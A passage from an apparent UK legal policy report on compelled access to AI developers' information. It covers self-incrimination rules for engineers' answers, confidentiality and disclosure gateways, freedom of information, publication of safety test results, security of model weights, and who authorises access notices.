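Section 174 restricts the prosecution and the FCA, but not a co-defendant. If a developer and its engineer stand trial together, the developer might try to use the engineer's compelled answers to blame her, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. The SFO wording is safer for her because it restricts anyone's use of the statement against her.

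### Data protection: refusing some questions and answering others

Under section 143 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a person can refuse to give information that would reveal evidence of most crimes and so expose them to prosecution. They cannot refuse because the information would reveal an offence under the Act itself, but prosecutors may not use their statement to convict them of that offence. Prosecutors can still use the statement if the person is charged with answering falsely, or if the person both contradicts the statement at trial and raises it there.

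The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added interview notices, which let the data protection regulator question people who work or used to work for a company it suspects of a breach. The rules on refusal and later use closely follow section 143, but they protect only the individual. The regulator could therefore use an engineer's answers as evidence when it fines her employer.

An engineer could easily misunderstand this arrangement. If the regulator asks her how a chatbot got into another company's customer database, and a truthful answer would reveal a computer misuse offence, she can refuse to answer. If she does answer, the statutory restriction on using her answer would not protect her in a computer misuse prosecution, because it applies only to prosecutions under the Data Protection Act. She would have to ask the trial judge to exclude the answer. An AI power based on this one should require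 inspectors to explain the right to refuse before the interview.

| Provision | Whom it protects | Where it bars the answer | When the bar lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Justice Act 1987, section 2(8) | Whoever made the statement | Prosecutions and, read literally, civil cases | Prosecution for misleading the SFO; or the defendant contradicts the statement and raises it |
| Insolvency Act 1986, section 433, as amended in 1999 | Whoever made the statement | Criminal trials | Prosecution for a listed offence; or the defendant raises the statement |
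| Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 174 | Whoever made the statement to an investigator | Criminal trials and market abuse fines | Prosecution for a false statement; or the defendant raises the statement |
| Data Protection Act 2018, section 143 | The person or company that answered | Trials for offences under the Act | Prosecution for a false answer; or the defendant contradicts the statement and raises it |
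| Interview notices, added in 2025 | The individual interviewed | Trials for offences under the Act | As for section 143 |

### Evidence that investigators find through an answer

None of these provisions expressly bars using an answer to find other evidence (derivative use). If the engineer says that her manager texted her to switch off the monitoring, prosecutors cannot use her statement against her, but they can obtain the text message and show it to a jury. A defence lawyer might argue that the message is evidence "relating to the statement", but those words more naturally mean evidence about what she said.

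US law goes further. In *Kastigar v United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the government can force a witness to testify only if prosecutors may not use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. If they later charge the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

It can be very hard to prove that a prosecution made no use of compelled testimony. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to the US Congress about secret arms sales to Iran under a guarantee that his testimony would not be used against him. A jury later convicted him of three offences, but in 1990 a federal appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year.

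A similar rule for AI incidents could make prosecution nearly impossible after a long interview, because investigators would have to show that they had found each log and witness independently of the interview. That drawback would probably outweigh the benefit of extra candour. Under the British approach, the judge can still exclude evidence found through an answer if using it would make the trial unfair.

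Inspectors can avoid much of the difficulty by collecting the logs before they interview anyone and recording when they did so. Prosecutors could then show that the engineer's answers did not lead to this evidence. The record would also help in an American prosecution, where the court might apply the stricter rule to answers that a British authority had compelled.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill leaves out

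UK Parliament's explanatory notes to the bill as introduced describe an exception to the bill's information powers for lawyers' communications, but none for self-incrimination. The bill has since changed, and the Lords still have to consider the Commons' latest amendments, according to Business Quarter. Anyone answering a notice should check the final Act, particularly the provisions that began as clauses 20, 46 and 47, as well as any regulations made under the AI agent clause.

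If the final Act doesn't mention self-incrimination, a court would first have to decide whether people can refuse to answer. It might well follow *Green* and hold that they cannot refuse questions about an incident. Inspectors could also argue that Parliament expressly protected legal advice and would have done the same for self-incriminating answers if it had wanted to protect them. However, the House of Lords rejected a similar argument in *Morgan Grenfell*.

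If the court agreed with the inspectors, the engineer would have to answer, and nothing in the Act would limit how her answers could be used afterwards. Her main protection at a criminal trial would be section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

### What section 78 can and cannot do

Section 78 allows a judge in England and Wales to exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair. The judge considers all the circumstances, including how investigators obtained the evidence. Northern Ireland has an equivalent rule, and Scottish judges have their own power to exclude unfair evidence.

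A judge would very probably exclude a long compelled interview in which an engineer explained her part in a hospital incident, because admitting it would repeat what happened to Saunders. The judge is also a public authority under the Human Rights Act and so must respect the engineer's right to a fair trial.

It is harder to predict whether prosecutors could use a short factual answer. In *Brown v Stott* (2000), police suspected a woman of drink-driving and used a statutory power to make her say who had driven her car. The Privy Council allowed prosecutors to use her answer. The European Court took a similar view in the speeding case *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), partly because people who choose to keep and drive cars accept certain obligations. A prosecutor could argue that a company that chooses to sell powerful AI agents also accepts obligations, including having to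 say who was supervising one. That argument is weaker against a junior engineer who could go to prison, since the motoring cases involved a simple question and modest penalties.

Section 78 also gives little help if Parliament has expressly allowed prosecutors to use the answers. In *R v Staines and Morrissey* (1997), inspectors had compelled answers from two people whom a jury later convicted of insider dealing. The legislation at the time allowed prosecutors to use such answers. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions, even though the European Court had already decided *Saunders*, because excluding the answers under section 78 would in effect have repealed the statute. The Human Rights Act would give the defence more to argue today, but a statute with no provision on the use of compelled answers would still be better for the engineer than one that expressly allowed it.

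The section does not affect a regulator's decision to impose a civil penalty, which is the main sanction in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Official Receiver v Stern* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that using compelled statements to ban someone from running companies does not necessarily make the proceedings unfair. A developer would therefore find it hard to keep its own answers out of a dispute about a civil penalty.

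The engineer also has to decide how much to say while the hospital's systems are still down, but a trial judge may not rule on whether to exclude the answers under section 78 until years later. The airport questioning power in *Beghal* shows why a statutory rule is useful even when it seems clear how the courts would rule. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that a judge would inevitably exclude compelled answers, but Parliament still added an express restriction to the legislation in 2019.

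### Promises from prosecutors

If the Act doesn't restrict the use of answers, prosecutors could promise not to use them. In *AT&T Istel v Tully* (1993), a company suing over an alleged fraud wanted a man to disclose what had happened to its money. He claimed the privilege against self-incrimination, but the House of Lords ordered him to comply because the Crown Prosecution Service had agreed not to use his disclosures as evidence against him.

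In early 2020, people who had worked on the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower indicated that they might refuse to answer questions at the public inquiry into the fire there, which killed 72 people. The hearings went ahead only after the Attorney General undertook that prosecutors would not use an individual's oral evidence to the inquiry against that individual.

An inspector cannot give this promise alone, because the Health and Safety Executive and the data protection regulator bring their own prosecutions, Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate prosecutors, and private individuals can sometimes prosecute. Negotiating a promise after an incident would take time that inspectors might not have. A restriction in the Act would cover everyone from the start, but ministers probably cannot create one through regulations unless the Act gives them that power.

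### Candour and later enforcement

The argument for a wide restriction is that people will tell inspectors more if their answers cannot be used to convict them. The closest comparison is air accident investigation. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham airshow in 2015 and killed 11 people, Sussex Police asked the High Court for material held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. In 2016 the court let the police have cockpit footage, but refused them the pilot's interviews with investigators and the results of tests done after the crash. It feared that disclosure would make people less willing to speak openly to investigators.

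The restriction did not stop prosecutors from bringing a manslaughter case against the pilot. A jury acquitted him in 2019, and nobody can tell whether his interviews would have changed the verdict. The court's view about candour was also a prediction. Even with a use restriction, an engineer would still have other reasons for caution, such as the risk of losing her job or being sued in California.

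Limiting the use of compelled answers hinders prosecutors most when an offence depends on what someone knew. Logs can show that an AI agent entered a hospital's network, but an engineer's answer may be the only proof that she noticed and let it continue. If prosecutors cannot use that answer, a computer misuse case could fail, but inspectors would still have learned how the incident happened and could warn other hospitals.

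It is reasonable to treat civil penalties differently and let a regulator use a company's compelled answers to fine it, because companies do not need the same protection from pressure as people do. If the regulator could not use those answers, the company would have less reason to fix the problems it admitted, and the regulator might have to spend months proving facts that nobody disputes.

The balance changes if the regulator can fine individuals. An amendment on the UK Parliament website would let regulators penalise senior executives personally if a company's breach of certain duties involved their consent, connivance or neglect. If Parliament adopted a similar rule for AI incidents, a company's head of testing would have as much reason to be careful in an interview as someone facing a criminal charge. Any restriction on using compelled answers should therefore cover personal penalties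 as well as prosecutions.

This limit would leave testers with almost everything they need. A regulator investigating an individual would have to build its case from records and other witnesses, and it might have to drop a case where only the individual's own answer showed fault. In return, inspectors could tell an engineer at the start of an interview exactly what she risked, and she would have much less reason to refuse to answer.

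### Wording for an AI testing power

A restriction along these lines could go in the Act:

> 1. A person must answer a question under this power even if the answer might incriminate them.
> 2. Nobody may use an individual's answer as evidence against that individual in criminal proceedings, or in proceedings to impose a penalty on them.
> 3. Nobody may use a company's answer as evidence against that company in criminal proceedings.
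> 4. If an individual prepares all or part of a company's answer, paragraph 2 applies as if that part were the individual's own answer.
> 5. Paragraphs 2 and 3 do not apply in proceedings for perjury, or for knowingly or recklessly giving a false or misleading answer under this power.
> 6. Paragraphs 2 and 3 also do not apply if the individual or company gives evidence that contradicts the answer, and first introduces the answer into the proceedings or asks a question about it.
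> 7. "Answer" includes an explanation written to comply with a notice. It does not include a record that existed before the notice, or anything a model produces during a test.
> 8. This section does not prevent the use of other evidence found through an answer. A court may still exclude that evidence if using it would be unfair.

Paragraph 4 addresses a gap in the existing models. When a developer receives a notice, an engineer may have to write the explanation of a failure, but the answer is legally the company's. Without paragraph 4, a prosecutor could argue that the restriction protected only the developer, even if the explanation described the engineer's own mistake.

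The word "recklessly" in paragraph 5 could worry honest engineers, who often have to guess why a model did something. Someone who says "I think the model misread the instruction, but we haven't tested that" should be safe, but someone who presents the same guess as fact might not be. Inspectors can help by asking people to separate what they saw from what they infer. This would also give testers explanations to check by running the model again.

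Even with these paragraphs, inspectors should stop compelling answers once they suspect the engineer of a crime. Criminal investigators should then interview her separately, after telling her she may remain silent. Anything she chooses to tell them would fall outside the restriction, so inspectors should make clear which kind of interview she is in.

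## Commercially sensitive material: limits on storage, sharing and publication

A developer that receives an access notice may worry more about disclosing its trade secrets than its correspondence with lawyers. Testers could learn how it trains its models, which safety problems it has not solved and what it plans to release next. But a company can rarely refuse a UK notice on the ground that its answer would be valuable to a competitor. In *Alfred Crompton Amusement Machines v Customs and Excise (No 2)* (1973), a tax case, Lord Cross said that confidentiality "is not a separate head of privilege".

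Commercial sensitivity can make a demand disproportionate. For example, a demand for a copy of a model's weights might be disproportionate if testers could work on the developer's servers instead. Most other material is protected by limits on what officials may do with it after they receive it. These limits protect the developer less than a right to refuse would, because a court can punish a leak but cannot undo it, but they are much better for testers, who still see the material.

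### The duty that officials owe

Officials who obtain confidential information by compulsion owe a duty of confidence even if the Act they rely on doesn't mention one. In *Marcel v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1992), police had seized documents during a fraud investigation, and a party to a separate civil case wanted them. The Court of Appeal held that the police could use the documents only for public purposes, such as investigating crime, and could not simply give them to a private litigant. The police would have to produce the documents if a court ordered it, but the owner could object first. A hospital suing a developer therefore could not get the developer's files from AISI just by asking, though it could apply for a court order.

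The UK Supreme Court applied the same principle in *R (Ingenious Media) v HMRC* (2016). A senior tax official had discussed Ingenious Media and its founder, Patrick McKenna, with two journalists in an off-the-record briefing on film investment schemes. The legislation let HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) disclose taxpayers' information for the purposes of its functions, and HMRC argued that good relations with the press helped it collect tax. The court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that such general words did not permit officials to discuss individual taxpayers with journalists whenever they thought it useful. It also held that the journalists' promise not to publish made no difference. An AISI official who briefed a reporter about an unreleased model to correct a hostile story would face the same problem.

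A strong enough public interest overrides the duty of confidence. In *Woolgar v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (1999), police had interviewed a nurse after a patient's death but had not charged her. The Court of Appeal let them pass the interview to the nursing regulator, which was considering whether she was fit to practise. It added that the police should normally tell the person affected before disclosing the material, so that they can go to court. AISI could probably rely on *Woolgar* to warn a health regulator about a dangerous model, but it would have to judge the public interest itself and might get it wrong.

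The duty also does not stop a public body from using what it has learned. In *R v Licensing Authority, ex p Smith Kline & French* (1989), a drug company had given the medicines regulator confidential data about its ulcer treatment, and competitors later applied to sell their own versions. The House of Lords held that the regulator could use the company's data when it considered the competitors' applications. AISI could likewise use a weakness it found in one developer's model to design tests for other developers' models, as long as it did not reveal whose model it had found the weakness in.

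Human rights law gives some protection against disclosure that a statute appears to require. In *Veolia*, a local resident wanted to inspect the council's waste contract under an Act that let electors examine a council's accounts and related documents. The Court of Appeal held that confidential commercial information could count as a possession protected by human rights law, so it read the right to inspect as excluding such information unless disclosure was justified. Parliament later added an exception to the legislation for commercially confidential information, which applies unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

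The Trade Secrets Regulations 2018 protect information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights and unpublished training methods would normally qualify. The regulations do not let a developer refuse a notice, because the EU directive behind them did not affect public authorities' powers to demand information. They are more useful in court, where a judge can restrict who sees the documents and attends the hearing. When a developer answers a notice, it should mark only what it considers a trade secret and briefly explain why, so that officials can tell which material is sensitive.

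### Three regimes compared

A duty that depends on judges' views of the public interest is hard for officials to apply in their daily work, so many Acts specify when they may disclose information they have obtained. The Acts usually do this through disclosure gateways, provisions that name who may receive the information and for what purpose.

Sections 348 to 352 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 are among the strictest limits on disclosure. The Financial Conduct Authority may not disclose confidential information about anyone's business unless a statutory exception, known as a gateway, applies or it has consent from the person who supplied the information and, if different, the person it concerns. The rule also binds former staff, outside experts and anyone to whom they pass the information. It does not cover information that is already lawfully public, or a summary from which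 nobody could identify a person or company. Wrongful disclosure carries up to two years in prison, but people have a defence if they had no reason to suspect that the information was confidential and took proper care.

This strictness can delay explanations the public wants. The authority's predecessor investigated the near-collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and announced the outcome in a short statement in December 2010. MPs and others demanded a full account. The regulator needed the bank's consent to publish confidential material, and released a report of more than 400 pages a year later.

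Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 leaves more to officials' judgement. It covers information about a business that the Competition and Markets Authority and other public bodies obtain through their competition and consumer work, and it applies for as long as the business exists. An official may disclose information to help the authority do its job, but must first consider whether the purpose requires disclosure and whether to leave out anything that might significantly harm the company's legitimate interests. The maximum penalty is again two years in prison.

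The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators share information more freely. According to UK Parliament's explanatory notes, new regulation 6 would let them share information they hold with each other, ministers, law enforcement bodies, GCHQ and other UK public authorities. The information would have to be relevant and proportionate to the purpose. New regulation 6A would let recipients pass it on only to similar bodies for similar purposes, unless they have consent from the source and from any person or business the information would identify. A disclosure within these rules would not breach any duty of confidentiality.

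The government widened the permitted purposes in February to include "any other matter relating to cyber security and resilience". Narayan said this would let regulators work with regulators the bill does not cover, such as the financial regulators that may come to oversee the same cloud companies. Spencer called the wording "remarkably broad", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2026), and asked what it would allow that the bill did not already. Narayan declined to list examples because methods of attack vary so much. A developer that reports an incident to one regulator could therefore be unable to predict which other public bodies would read its account.

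New regulation 6B would go further by letting the data protection regulator, which also supervises digital services' cyber security, use information it obtains under the regulations for any of its functions, if it considers that necessary and proportionate. So a developer's explanation of a security failure could lead to a data protection investigation. *Marcel* would not prevent this, because Parliament would have expressly allowed the new use.

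| | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Enterprise Act 2002, Part 9 | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, regulations 6 and 6A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No disclosure without consent or a gateway | No disclosure without consent or a gateway | Regulators may share with listed bodies, which face limits on passing it on |
| Commercial harm | Protected by the general bar | Officials must consider it before disclosing | Counts only as part of proportionality |
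| Sharing abroad | Through gateways in Treasury regulations | Through a gateway with its own list of considerations | With similar authorities, since October in fewer countries |
| Maximum prison term for wrongful disclosure | Two years | Two years | None in the notes to the bill as introduced |

Without a criminal offence, a developer whose secrets leaked would mainly have to sue or complain, and the official responsible might face only discipline at work. But an offence may make nervous officials refuse to share information that another regulator urgently needs. The defence in the financial services legislation reduces that problem. An AI access power could reduce it further by punishing only people who knew they had no right to disclose the information, or did not care whether they had one.

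Confidentiality may also encourage companies to be open, though the evidence is thin. Organisations had a legal duty to report incidents under the existing regulations, but according to the notes they reported only 13 in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, and regulators learned of some prominent attacks from the press. The government blamed this partly on the regulations' narrow scope, so the figures don't show how many more reports stronger confidentiality rules would have produced.

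### Which countries may receive information

After Brexit, *The Network and Information Systems (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* amended the old regulation 6, on information sharing, to refer to public authorities in the EU. The bill as introduced would have let regulators share information with authorities anywhere in the world that did similar work. Telecompaper reported that in October 2026 the government moved to restrict this to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

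MPs had rejected a different limit in June by 246 votes to 162. According to UK Parliament's record of the vote, it would have stopped regulators from sending information abroad to help prosecute crimes committed outside the UK if the minister had determined that the receiving country could not guarantee a fair trial. A list of countries is much easier to apply during an incident than a judgement about foreign courts. However, a country's place on the list does not prove that the agency receiving a developer's secrets will store them safely or keep them from the country's own companies. Under the Enterprise Act's overseas gateway, officials must consider factors such as the seriousness of the matter and how the other country protects people against self-incrimination.

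The list leaves out some obvious partners for AI testing. Four of the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes set up in 2024 (Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are outside the permitted area. If an AI agent disrupted power companies in Britain and Japan on the same night, a British regulator could not use this gateway to send the developer's logs to Japanese testers. It could ask the developer to send them, or publish a warning that contained nothing confidential. Either would take time, and a general warning would be much less useful to the testers than the logs.

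### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can ask a public authority for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and it must normally reply within 20 working days. Requests about AISI should now go to the Cabinet Office, which took responsibility for the institute under the *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. A journalist might, for example, ask for everything AISI holds on Model M, including a safety report the developer supplied and the results of AISI's own hacking tests.

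Section 41 exempts information that the department obtained from someone else, if disclosing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person or another could sue. This should cover the developer's report. It is less likely to cover results that AISI's testers produced themselves, unless those results reveal something the developer supplied. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a journalist requested the council's agreement with Ryanair over the airline's use of the local airport. The tribunal held that section 41 did not apply, because the council had not "obtained" a contract that it had agreed to. For the same reason, section 41 might not protect AISI's testing agreements with developers from disclosure.

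Section 43 fills some of that gap by exempting trade secrets and information whose disclosure would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests, whoever produced it. But the department must disclose the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If AISI found that a model on sale to hospitals could be tricked into attacking their networks, disclosure would harm the developer's commercial interests, but the public would have a strong reason to know. The department could still withhold instructions for the attack under the national security exemption.

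The developer has little control over this argument. The department should normally consult the developer, but only the journalist can complain to the Information Commissioner about a refusal. The case can then go to a tribunal, where the developer can ask to take part. When the developer answers a notice, it cannot know how a tribunal will weigh the public interest two years later.

Section 44 removes most of that uncertainty. It exempts information that another enactment forbids the authority to disclose, with no public interest test. In *BUAV v Information Commissioner* (2008), an anti-vivisection group asked the Home Office for details from applications to experiment on animals. Legislation made it a crime for officials to disclose information that they had reasonable grounds to believe applicants had given in confidence. The Court of Appeal held that the Home Office could withhold the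 details, despite the group's argument that a claim for breach of confidence would have failed. In *Ofcom v Morrissey* (2011), the Upper Tribunal held that freedom of information tribunals cannot review an authority's decision not to use a disclosure gateway, so a requester would have to seek judicial review.

Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the protection a document receives could depend on which public body holds it. If the energy regulator obtained an AI agent's logs and passed them to AISI, regulation 6A would forbid AISI to pass them on freely, so section 44 would very probably apply to AISI's copy. The notes to the bill as introduced describe regulation 6 as permitting the energy regulator to share information, not as forbidding all other disclosure, so the regulator might have to rely on sections 41 and 43 for its own copy. An AI access power should have one rule that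 applies to the information whoever holds it and covers test results as well as documents the developer supplies.

Even a statutory bar on disclosure does not fully protect environmental information, which comes under separate regulations from 2004 that override other laws against disclosure. A notice requiring figures for the electricity used in a training run could produce such information. The regulations have an exception for commercial confidentiality, but it is subject to a public interest test and does not protect information about emissions.

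A complete bar on disclosure would make it very hard for outsiders to check AISI's work. They could not find out whether it had missed a problem or tested one developer's models more gently than another's. A time limit would help, because frontier models go out of date quickly. For example, the bar on test results could end after three years, while the bar on weights and training methods lasted as long as they stayed secret.

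### Publishing test results

Publishing what AISI learned under a notice would reveal it to the developer's competitors, so AISI would need clear authority to publish. It could argue that warning people about dangerous models is one of its functions. That argument would be much stronger than HMRC's in *Ingenious*, which concerned a private conversation with two journalists rather than a considered public report. But a developer could still ask a court to stop publication while the parties argued over what the general wording of AISI's functions allowed. An express power to publish would avoid that delay.

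The Competition and Markets Authority often publishes a range in place of a sensitive figure. AISI could similarly report that a model completed between 60% and 70% of a set of hacking tasks, without describing the developer's settings or unreleased tools. Readers would learn roughly how dangerous the model was, but other researchers could not repeat the test and might not spot a mistake in AISI's scoring.

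Peer review does not require publication, though. AISI could let two or three independent researchers examine the full results under the same confidentiality rules as its staff. These researchers could then state publicly whether the results support AISI's conclusions. Hundreds of other researchers who might have noticed something odd would not see the full results, but this review would catch more errors than asking the developer to check the report, particularly errors in the developer's favour.

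The developer should still see a draft, because it may notice a factual mistake or a secret that the testers did not recognise. It also has an obvious interest in delay. The following wording would set a limit:

> 1. AISI may publish findings from a test under this power to inform the public about a serious risk.
> 2. AISI must leave out commercially sensitive information unless the public needs it to understand the risk or protect themselves.
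> 3. AISI must give the developer five working days to comment on a draft.
> 4. AISI may shorten or omit that period if waiting would put people or essential services at risk.

Sometimes a public warning would itself cause harm. If Model M found a flaw in software that runs power stations, AISI should tell the software's maker and the operators before it tells the public. Under the bill, a digital service provider, IT contractor or data centre operator that has sent its full incident report must then identify customers likely to have been affected and give them relevant details, according to Business Quarter. That warning would come from the company responsible, possibly days after the incident, so AISI should be able to contact those customers directly when they need to act sooner.

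### American testers

In November 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out with Anthropic's cooperation. Joint work lets each side check the other's results, and because most frontier developers are American, the US government may have seen versions of a model that AISI has not. Information that a developer hands over only under threat of a penalty needs firmer rules.

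The October restriction leaves the US on the list of permitted countries, but that would not necessarily allow AISI to share material with it. The overseas gateway in regulation 6 is for the regulators that the bill covers, and AISI is not one of them. If the energy regulator gave AISI a developer's logs, regulation 6A would let AISI pass them to various British bodies, but AISI would need consent to send them to the US. The energy regulator could send them directly, but in an emergency, officials would have to know this and find the right person to send the logs.

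Once the logs reached the American testers, British law would do little to control them. A US statute makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and American freedom of information law exempts trade secrets. Neither stops one US agency from sharing the logs with another, perhaps one deciding whether to buy the developer's products or restrict its exports. The developer may fear this more than a leak to the press. It may also doubt that the testers would be free to refuse a request from their own government, given the White House's intervention in September.

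AISI could agree conditions with its counterpart in advance, covering who may read the material, what they may use it for and when they must delete it. It could also share a warning without the commercially sensitive details. American power companies would need to know within hours that Model M can break into a certain control system, but they would not need its training history. An access power should let AISI send such an urgent warning without the developer's consent, and require either consent or a confidentiality agreement for anything more. However, American testers could not immediately reproduce the finding from the warning alone, so they might hesitate to act on it.

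### Contractors and people who change jobs

Outside firms can test more models and bring skills that AISI lacks, but they also give thieves and competitors another way to reach sensitive material. In 2024 hackers attacked a contractor that ran payroll services for the Ministry of Defence and exposed the records of more than 270,000 service personnel, reservists and veterans. The ministry's own security could not prevent a breach at the contractor. An AI access power should therefore bind contractors directly, as the financial services legislation does, instead of relying only on each contract. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors, but it protects categories such as defence and intelligence, not trade secrets in general.

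A firm that tests for AISI may also work for the developer's competitors. *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998) shows how seriously courts can take the risk this poses to confidential information. The accountancy firm KPMG had learned a great deal about the finances of Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei while helping him with a court case. It then agreed to investigate an agency he had run, and set up barriers to keep the two groups of staff apart. The House of Lords stopped KPMG because the barriers did not remove the risk that his information would reach the other team. Firms hired by AISI would not have the same relationship with the developer, but the developer could ask AISI for barriers that meet the standard KPMG's did not.

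AISI could refuse to hire any firm that works for another frontier developer, but that might leave few to choose from, since frontier developers are the main customers for this kind of testing. It would have more choice if it instead named the individuals allowed to see the material and barred them from competing work on the same subject for, say, a year. If AISI also tells the developer who these people are, the developer can object to a particular person before testing starts.

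AISI's staff are attractive to developers for the same reasons that AISI hired them. Former employees may use their general skill and knowledge in a new job, though not trade secrets. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a poultry company and started a rival business selling chickens from refrigerated vans in the same area. The company complained that he was using what he knew about its customers, routes and prices, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him for that reason.

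A tester who moves to a competitor could therefore use her experience of designing hacking tests, but not the developer's unpublished method for training a model to find software flaws. Cases between the two are harder to judge, such as when she knows that an expensive approach to training failed. She could steer her new employer away from that approach without revealing any documents, and the developer would probably never find out.

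Government rules on outside appointments can impose a waiting period or conditions on civil servants who leave for a related job. A long wait would protect the developer best, but AISI recruits from the same small group of specialists as the companies, and many might refuse to join if they could not work in the industry for two years afterwards. Limiting what each tester sees would be better. For example, someone running ordinary queries does not need the training records. However, testers who see only one developer's material may miss patterns that appear across several models, and finding such patterns is one of the best reasons for having a public tester.

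### Other companies' secrets

A developer's files contain other people's confidential information, such as a bank's instructions to its customer service agent or the terms on which a publisher licensed its archive. A promise to keep this information secret does not normally prevent the developer from answering a valid notice. In *Tournier v National Provincial Bank* (1923), the Court of Appeal accepted that a bank's duty of confidence to a customer does not apply when the law compels disclosure. A foreign court, such as one in New York, might not treat a British notice as compulsion under a contract governed by its own law, so the developer could still face a claim there.

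A bank whose instructions AISI reads in a developer's logs may not know about the notice. A rule requiring everyone concerned to consent before AISI publishes the instructions or sends them abroad would protect the bank, but AISI might have to contact thousands of companies about one set of logs. AISI could avoid most of this by asking the developer to remove customers' names and instructions before handing over the logs. The testers might then be unable to tell whether an agent misbehaved by itself or followed a customer's badly written instructions. In that case, they should get the instructions only for the sessions that went wrong.

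The developer may want to see what others have told AISI. In *Alfred Crompton*, the tax authorities had asked other traders for confidential information to help value the company's amusement machines. The House of Lords let the authorities withhold it from the company, partly because traders might stop cooperating if their information could reach a competitor. AISI could make a similar argument for withholding a competitor's test results. But if AISI relied on those results to penalise the developer, fairness would require it to disclose at least their substance.

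### Theft from the tester

Limits on disclosure do not prevent theft. According to TheyWorkForYou, Narayan told MPs that the existing regulations specifically require regulators to keep information from inspections secure, and that regulators must also act reasonably and follow data protection law. Data protection law covers personal data, so it would not generally protect a model's weights or a list of its weaknesses. On Narayan's account, the specific security duty also depends on how the regulator obtained the information. An AI access power should have a security duty that applies equally to material from notices, inspections and tests.

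Governments sometimes lose valuable data. In 2007 HMRC lost two discs containing the child benefit records of 25 million people after a junior official put them in the internal post. Banks could monitor the affected accounts for fraud, but nobody could monitor the use of stolen model weights in the same way, because the thief could run the model on private computers with its safeguards removed.

The developer might also find it hard to get compensation. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued the company behind Currys PC World after hackers attacked it. The High Court struck out his claim for breach of confidence because the company had not itself disclosed or misused his information. It also struck out his negligence claim, partly because data protection law already imposed a duty. A developer whose weights were stolen might have a better claim in negligence, since data protection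 law would not cover the weights and the financial loss could be very large, but the outcome is uncertain. Legislation could provide for compensation if AISI failed to meet its security duty. Ministers might resist this because the weights of one frontier model could be worth more than AISI's annual budget.

The simplest way to avoid the liability is to leave the weights with the developer. If AISI had to hold a copy, its security should at least match the developer's. The National Cyber Security Centre should also approve the arrangements, because the developer's own security might be poor. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to resist the most capable states. Protection close to that level would probably require computers cut off from the internet, guarded rooms and a small number of vetted testers.

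Those precautions would slow the testing. An agent could not download a tool it needed, an outside expert might wait weeks for clearance, and two teams could not easily work on the model at once. AISI would also need suitable computers before it served the notice, because it could not build a secure facility in the days after a hospital's network failed. When the testing ended, AISI should delete the weights, have somebody outside the testing team check that no copies remained, and confirm this to the developer in writing.

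## Authorising a notice, hearing the developer and deciding appeals

If an appeal automatically suspends an access notice, a developer three weeks from releasing a model can avoid pre-release testing by appealing. If the developer has to comply before its appeal is decided, testers may already have read its files by the time a judge rules the notice unlawful. The procedure has to limit both risks, starting with who authorises the notice.

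### Who signs

The quickest option is to let an official sign the notice alone, as with the data protection regulator's notices and the ordinary information notices in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The official will know the technical facts, but may also have planned the test and so be slow to see that the notice is excessive. A senior colleague from outside the testing team could check it within a day.

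A minister is further from the testing and must answer to Parliament for the notice, but will rarely have time to read the technical case closely. The bill gives its national security powers to the Secretary of State. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's August list would also let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster use them. That minister normally works in the Cabinet Office, which now runs AISI, so one minister could be responsible for both the testers and the notice.

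Under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) usually needs the taxpayer's agreement or a tribunal's approval to give a third party, such as a business partner, a notice demanding documents. The tribunal must be satisfied that the tax officer is justified in giving the notice. HMRC normally has to tell the recipient what it wants and give the tribunal a summary of any objections, but the recipient has no right to attend the hearing. In *Derrin Brother Properties* (2016), the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to this procedure from recipients who complained that they had not seen HMRC's full reasons.

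Tribunal approval removes the recipient's right of appeal, leaving only judicial review. A developer might therefore prefer a notice signed by an official alone, if it could then argue its case in full before a tribunal. Approval also takes time. In 2021 Parliament removed the approval requirement for many notices to banks, partly because it was slowing HMRC's replies to foreign tax authorities.

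Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a surveillance warrant, but a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case the warrant takes effect at once, and the commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the commissioner can order the destruction of any material obtained under it. Commissioners refuse very few applications, which could mean that officials prepare them carefully or that the scrutiny is light.

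A judge's approval is most valuable when a later ruling could not repair the harm, as when a notice demands a copy of a model's weights or a large set of users' conversations. An official's signature and a good right of appeal should be enough for stored test results. A judge who hears only from AISI would need independent technical advice, which the commissioners can get from a panel of experts.

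### Showing the developer a draft and the reasons

Courts often require officials to hear from a company before acting against it, even if the Act doesn't mention this. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court also held by a majority that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before imposing the ban. The Treasury had no practical reason not to.

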